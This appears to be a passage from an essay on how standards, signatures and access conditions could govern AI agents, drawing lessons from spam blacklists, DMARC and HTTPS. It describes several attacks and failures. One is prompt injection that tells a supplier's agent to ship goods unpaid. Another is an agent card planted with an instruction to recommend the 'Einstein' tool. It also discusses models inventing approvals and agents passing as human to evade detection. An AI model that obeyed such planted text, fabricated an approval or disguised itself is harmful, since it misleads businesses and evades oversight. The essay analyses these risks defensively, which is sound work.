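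Security gives partners a reason to insist on a fixed format even when they could translate anything. A free-text order could include an instruction for the supplier's agent to ignore its other instructions and ship the goods without payment. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Xing and colleagues list it among the risks of communication between agents. A field that accepts only a whole number can't contain such an instruction, so a supplier's agent is safer if it never has to interpret a stranger's prose.

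An agent that can use a website also needs permission, or at least has to avoid being blocked. Many sites' terms forbid automated access, and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows that the law is still unsettled. Cloudflare has a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense. A shop can also require an account and close the account if it detects an agent. These obstacles matter most where one company owns the network and profits from keeping others out. An open protocol such as MCP has no owner who can shut agents out.

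### Why MCP spread anyway

MCP's adoption suggests that easy automatic translation does not make standards unnecessary. Developers adopted it widely after its release in November 2024, even though models could already write code to connect two services, as the agents in the Agora experiments had done a month before the release.

One reason is that translation makes it easier to join a standard as well as to leave one. A model can help a database company write an MCP server as easily as an adapter for one customer's agent, and the server will work with every agent that supports MCP. Most developers also had little to gain from a format of their own. If a private format is worth only half a unit more, a developer who relies on an adapter with a q of 0.9 still ends up half a unit worse off.

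MCP itself leaves some of the translation to the model. It fixes the form of a request, but developers describe their tools in ordinary language, and the model chooses a tool from those descriptions. Better models can therefore reduce how much a standard has to specify without making the standard useless.

But today's models are much better translators than those of 2024, and many early users of MCP had no established format to give up. MCP's success shows that a standard can spread among good translators. It is weaker evidence that users will stay with a standard if a large group later finds one it prefers.

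### An approval that never took place

Even a perfect translator can't turn a message into a commitment. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, describe two early agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, that labelled each message as an act, such as a request or a piece of information, and had rules for the commitments it created. Both remained largely in research, partly because they had no reliable way to verify identities across the internet. An adapter can easily translate a label that means "I promise", but the recipient still needs to know who made the promise and what happens if they break it.

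Suppose a supplier's order format requires the name of the manager who approved the purchase, but the pump maker's agent no longer asks a manager. An adapter can rename the field and reformat the date, but it can't supply an approval that never took place. A model used as an adapter might invent one, as some models did when they filled in a server's "confirm" setting by themselves, and the supplier would receive a correctly formatted order with a false approval.

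A digital signature makes this harder. If the manager signs the exact text of the approval, even an adapter that only renames a field will make the signature check fail. The pump maker would have to attach the signed original, and the supplier's software would need to recognise its format. Partners who demand such proof can therefore keep some pressure on others to conform in both format and conduct, however good translation becomes.

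Automatic translation does little to weaken rules that partners can't check, because the need for compatibility never made agents follow them. But it could weaken rules that partners do enforce. If a supplier's A2A agent refused orders without a signed approval, the pump maker's agent could order through the supplier's website as a human customer would. To prevent this, the supplier would have to require signed approvals from its human customers too.

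## Can access be made to depend on safe conduct?

If enough suppliers refuse orders that lack a manager's signed approval, the pump maker has a commercial reason to keep its manager involved, whatever it thinks of the rule. The signed approval is then an access condition, which an agent must meet before a partner, service or network will deal with it. Access conditions can put some of the same pressure on agents to follow a safety rule as they face to use a common message format, but only if partners can detect violations and will turn away business over them.

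### What a refusal has to cost

An owner who cares only about money will follow a rule if

C < d × s × V

An owner who weighs only these losses will follow a rule when C < d × s × V, where C is the cost of following it, d is the chance that partners detect a violation, s is the share of partners who then refuse to deal, and V is the value of access to all of them. Suppose access is worth 100 units, 30% of partners refuse violators, and they detect a violation 20% of the time. The expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 units, so the owner will break a rule that costs 10 to follow. If detection rises to 50%, the expected loss is 15 and the owner will follow the rule. The cost and the expected loss are equal when partners detect one violation in three. If detection stayed at 20%, more than half of the partners would have to refuse violators for the owner to follow the rule.

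With a message format, d and s are both close to 1, so an agent that garbles its orders loses nearly all of the 100 units, and nobody has to organise the refusals.

The formula treats all partners as equally valuable. In practice a few large ones can make up most of s, so two partners that provide 40% of an agent's access could enforce the rule alone. The formula also assumes that a violator can't come back under another name.

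In the earlier example of eleven agents, a partner lost more than it gained by refusing a rule-breaker. But refusal makes sense when the violation hurts the partner directly, which is how email developed one of the internet's most successful access conditions.

### How mail servers stopped carrying spam for strangers

In the mid-1990s most mail servers were open relays, which passed on mail from anyone to anyone. Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013) explains that administrators left them open so that users could still send mail when their own server was down. Around 1997, administrators began blocking mail from Cyber Promotions, an early mass spammer, so the company sent its advertisements through other firms' relays. These relays followed SMTP correctly, so their owners did not need to close them to stay compatible with other mail servers.

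Several groups then published blacklists of open relays' internet addresses. A receiving server could check each connecting server against a list and reject all mail from those listed. This blocked legitimate messages too, and Associated Press' *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006) notes that this put pressure on the relays' operators. When their own users' mail started bouncing, administrators closed their relays and asked to have them removed from the list.

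In *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, Hoffman (2002) tested whether 500 randomly chosen mail servers would deliver a message for an outsider, and repeated the test with new samples over four and a half years to measure the change.

| Date of test | Servers that delivered the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | Under 1% |

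The sample came from subscribers to an email trade association's mailing lists, whose administrators were probably more careful than most. Spamhaus reports that the total number of active open relays kept growing through 2001 and levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002 before falling. Both accounts can be right, since the number of mail servers was growing quickly. Tests by the security firm NTA Monitor found a similar fall. LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports that 91% of the servers NTA Monitor tested in 1997 were open, compared with 1% of British corporate servers in a later year.

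Blacklists were only partly responsible for the closing of open mail relays. The makers of mail software also changed their default settings so that new servers were closed unless someone opened them. One participant in a discussion among network operators recalled that competent administrators had already been closing their relays.

Still, the conditions for enforcement were unusually good. Anyone could detect an open relay by trying to send a message through it. Networks that refused its mail got less spam, so self-interest was reason enough to refuse. Refusing also cut a network off from fewer servers as the rule spread. Rejecting mail from every open relay would have cut it off from about half of the servers in Hoffman's sample in early 1998, but only about one in sixteen three years later.

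This suggests that a safety rule needs a critical mass of adopters before a service can require it and keep its users. Human approval of tool calls hasn't reached that point, since an MCP server that required it would still lose most of its users.

Closing the relays did not stop spam, which rose sharply in the last 18 months of Hoffman's survey. Spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open, so Hoffman went too far in concluding that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. But spammers clearly had alternatives. They moved to other insecure servers and then to computers they had infected with viruses. When one of the main blacklists closed in 2006, it still listed about 225,000 open relays, according to Dark Reading's *Spam Service Shuttered*, but spammers no longer needed them much.

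Open relays partly returned after most of the specialised lists had closed. Spamhaus recorded about 4,000 of them in 2012 and 2013, mostly caused by badly configured firewalls and security devices. Spamhaus runs blacklists, so it has an interest in showing that people still need them, but the cases suggest that a rule can weaken once nobody checks compliance.

### Gmail's conditions for bulk senders

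Closing a relay doesn't stop a spammer from forging a message's sender address. Three additions to the email system deal with this. With SPF, the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to do nothing about failures ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or reject them.

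Few domain owners adopted DMARC voluntarily. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) found an adoption rate of 4.6% and argued that the protocol needed outside incentives, because its main benefits come only once many domains use it. That year, the US government ordered its own agencies to adopt DMARC. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that their adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months.

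Large mail providers could come close to giving that order to the whole world, which no government could do. Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. Since February 2024, Google has also required anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC and to let people unsubscribe with one click. Yahoo introduced similar rules.

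Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025. It announced that Outlook.com would first send messages that failed the checks to the junk folder and later reject them. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes a similar progression, with more temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025.

The effects were large. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The share of the top 1.8 million domains with valid DMARC records also rose, from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026, according to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026). Valimail and EasyDMARC both sell DMARC services, but independent counts also show that adoption rose.

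Many senders did only what the providers required. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a DMARC record set to "none", which means the sender requests no action against forged mail. In July 2026, Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* counted 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record. Only 46.9% of them asked recipients to quarantine or reject all mail that failed the check, a slightly smaller share than the month before. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was "none" with no request for reports of forgeries.

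An access condition can therefore spread the part of a rule that partners check without spreading the protection the rule was meant to provide. If a supplier required an "approved" field on orders from the pump maker's agent, the agent would probably fill it in every time, whether or not a manager had read the order.

Google's rules also say that bulk senders should keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and Google withholds help with delivery problems from those above 0.3%. This condition is more promising because Google can count complaints from a very large number of recipients, whereas no protocol can check whether people want a message. A marketplace could judge purchasing agents similarly by counting disputed orders or suppliers' complaints, though this would work only for conduct that someone eventually notices and objects to.

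### The cost to small mail operators

A company that runs its own mail server has to set up the same records as a large sender, usually without specialist staff. The bulk rules do not apply to most small senders, but they apply permanently to any domain that has ever reached the threshold. People who forward mail from an old address can also have trouble. A customer who commented on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* never received a message needed to unlock event tickets, and suspected that Outlook.com had rejected it because it came through a personal domain the customer had used for over 20 years.

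Berezin found that 44.6% of popular domains that receive mail ran their own server in 2016, but only 22.4% did in July 2026. Google and Microsoft now receive mail for 38.6% of these domains. Much of this shift must have causes other than the bulk-sender rules, since it began long before them and hosted email is convenient. But Berezin also observes that it is very hard to get mail from a new, independent server accepted at scale.

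A firm that builds its own agent could end up in the same position. A website operator who doesn't know the pump maker's agent may find it easiest to admit only agents from a few famous companies. The pump maker might then go back to a commercial agent, even if its own was just as well behaved. Access conditions can reduce the number of modified agents without making any of them safer.

### Browsers that warned instead of refusing

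Web browsers used milder pressure to spread HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTPS keeps others on the network from reading or altering a page, and a certificate shows that the site controls its domain name. Many sites went without HTTPS for years because certificates cost money and most visitors didn't notice the difference.

In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. By Google's count, Chrome users loaded 30% to 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015, depending on device type, and 95% to 99% by about 2020. Free certificates from the non-profit Let's Encrypt, available since late 2015, also helped a great deal, and Google search had given HTTPS sites a small advantage since 2014. It is hard to say how much the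 warnings contributed, but they made it embarrassing for site owners not to use HTTPS at a time when switching had become cheap.

A browser can detect a missing certificate every time, so d is 1. The warnings also did the browser's maker very little harm, because users could still open the page. If Chrome had blocked half of the web in 2017, its users would have switched to another browser. For the same reason, Microsoft sent mail to the junk folder before it began rejecting it outright.

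Suppliers could treat agents the same way. They might accept small orders from an agent without a signed approval, but ask for a deposit on large ones or have a person check them first. That would cost the supplier less than refusing the orders and still give the pump maker a reason to comply.

### How agents can identify themselves

Most work on access conditions for agents so far concerns identity, which partners need before they can hold anyone responsible. A2A lets agents sign their cards but doesn't require it. On the open web, the leading proposal is Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agent signs each request to a website and publishes the key for checking its signatures at a fixed place on its owner's domain. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines how a site finds the key, but it is a draft from September, so the format could still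 change.

Signing has started but is not yet routine. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October, without an announcement, and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. Agent traffic seems to be concentrated. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that one security firm observed in a month. If both companies signed every request, websites could identify most of that traffic. For now, a site that refused unsigned requests would turn away most of Muse's users.

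The security firm could count only the agents it recognised. The head of a company that sells detection tools warned in an interview, *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), that undeclared agents can behave enough like people to escape notice. A strict condition for agents may even make detection less likely, because it gives owners a reason to pass their agents off as human visitors.

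A signature often identifies only the company that runs an agent, not the person using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that one agent may act for millions of people, whom the website can't tell apart. If one of them abuses the site, the site has to block all of them or none. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a code that stands for a single user, which lets the site act against one account without losing its other customers. Cloudflare sells protection against unwanted bots, so it stands to gain if websites adopt such schemes.

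Other proposals cover an agent's conduct more directly. In the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026), an agent's card states its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A website can check the number of requests against its own records, but can't easily verify the purpose. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) describe a design that would let websites limit an agent's requests without linking them to a particular sender. It could enforce the request limit in the earlier example of eleven agents without anyone having to give a name.

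### Payments, registries and NIST

Payment companies are well placed to set conditions, since a shop that can't get paid won't ship. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them payment codes to use in place of a customer's card number. Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests to shops, much as in Web Bot Auth. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the credit agency Experian now combines its identity checks on shopping agents with software that monitors what each agent does on a shop's site.

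A bank can fully enforce at least one rule of conduct, the customer's spending limit. If it declines every payment above that limit, the agent can't overspend with that card, however its owner has modified it. The bank has a reason to do this because it may have to cover fraud losses. But payment checks apply to only part of what agents do. Southern reports that most of the observed requests went to product and search pages rather than checkout.

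A registry could go further by requiring every agent to have an owner who is responsible for it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that links each agent to a legal person, and recommend that organisations admit only registered agents. China's identity codes for agents are an early step in this direction.

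In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It also proposed a project on applying existing methods of identification and authorisation to agents. NIST's guidance doesn't bind private companies, but a government or a large customer can make following it a condition of doing business. Such a requirement can work quickly when the buyer controls the organisations concerned, as with the order on DMARC, but it can also fail, as with the American rule that favoured OSI over TCP/IP.

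### Signed cards that aren't true

A valid signature shows who published a claim, not whether it is true. HTTPS certificates have a similar limitation. By the end of 2020, more than four in five phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, had valid certificates. Google removed Chrome's padlock symbol in 2023, partly because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) make the same point about A2A in *We Have All the Cards*. They checked 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found only 310 valid ones, though companies may keep many agents off the public web. Two people read every card and eventually judged 282 to be benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Its description included an instruction that when other agents recommended such tools, "Einstein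 should be the top recommendation". The publisher could still have signed that card with a valid signature.

The researchers then asked nine AI models to judge the same cards. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| AI judge | Suspicious or malicious cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
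| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 |

A firm that relied on Phi-4 would catch every bad card but turn away nearly half of the honest agents. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it would turn away hardly any honest agents, but that model caught only 69% of the attacks the researchers inserted into benign cards, while GPT-5.5 caught 97%.

Even a perfect judge could assess only a card's contents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, and they note that an agent with a harmless card may still act maliciously once it has a task. The pump maker's card could be accurate when signed and become false a week later if someone fine-tuned the model.

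Identity still helps because it lets partners remember how an operator has behaved. Crawlers whose operators had publicly promised to obey robots.txt did so more often than others, and a signature would stop impostors from damaging a careful operator's reputation. If a supplier discovers in a dispute that nobody approved an order, it can refuse that buyer's next order and warn others. But registering a new domain is cheap, so an operator with a bad record could return under a new name. Partners would therefore also have to be wary of newcomers, which again hurts small firms.

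### Refusals that hurt the wrong people

The owner of a blacklist or registry can do damage by mistake. Razvan Oprea describes how RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, had used a Spamhaus blacklist for over a decade when a member complained. RIPE NCC agreed that a wrongly listed member should still be able to contact it, and decided to exempt its members' addresses from the blacklist. An organisation that has to stay reachable can't refuse everyone on someone else's list.

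In the early 2000s, critics also objected to blacklists that tested servers without permission. A staff member of one list answered, in Internet News' *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate*, that people used the list by choice, because it worked. The networks made that choice, and the people whose mail bounced had no say in it.

The danger is greater when the gatekeeper has commercial interests, as Google did when it set conditions for Android manufacturers. Collins (2026) reports in *Keeping the internet authentic* that Cloudflare and browser makers are developing a protocol to verify legitimate visits by people and AI agents. Such a protocol could protect websites from much abuse. It could also give a few companies a say in which agents may use the web, and some browser makers also sell agents.

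### When excluded agents deal with each other

Refusals have less effect if excluded agents can find other partners. Let r be the share of the lost value that an agent can recover elsewhere. The expected loss from breaking a rule is then

d × s × V × (1 − r)

With 50% detection and 30% of partners refusing, the loss from breaking the rule was 15 units and keeping it cost 10, so the owner kept it. If the agent can recover half of what it loses, the loss falls to 7.5 units and the owner will break the rule. The owner will keep the rule only while r, the share of the loss the agent can recover, is below one third.

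Spammers recovered most of their access by moving from open relays to infected computers. A purchasing agent shut out of one network could similarly order from less demanding suppliers, or use a website as if it were a human customer. As more agents did this, suppliers would have more reason to serve them, and a second network could grow around the agents excluded from the first. The second network could even use A2A and MCP, since anyone may run the code.

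Refusing to deal with those who drop a safeguard puts more pressure on them when the refusing partners have something others lack. Few bulk senders can give up reaching everyone with a Gmail address, for example. But companies that trade mainly with one another could agree to skip manager approval and lose little when outsiders refused to deal with them.
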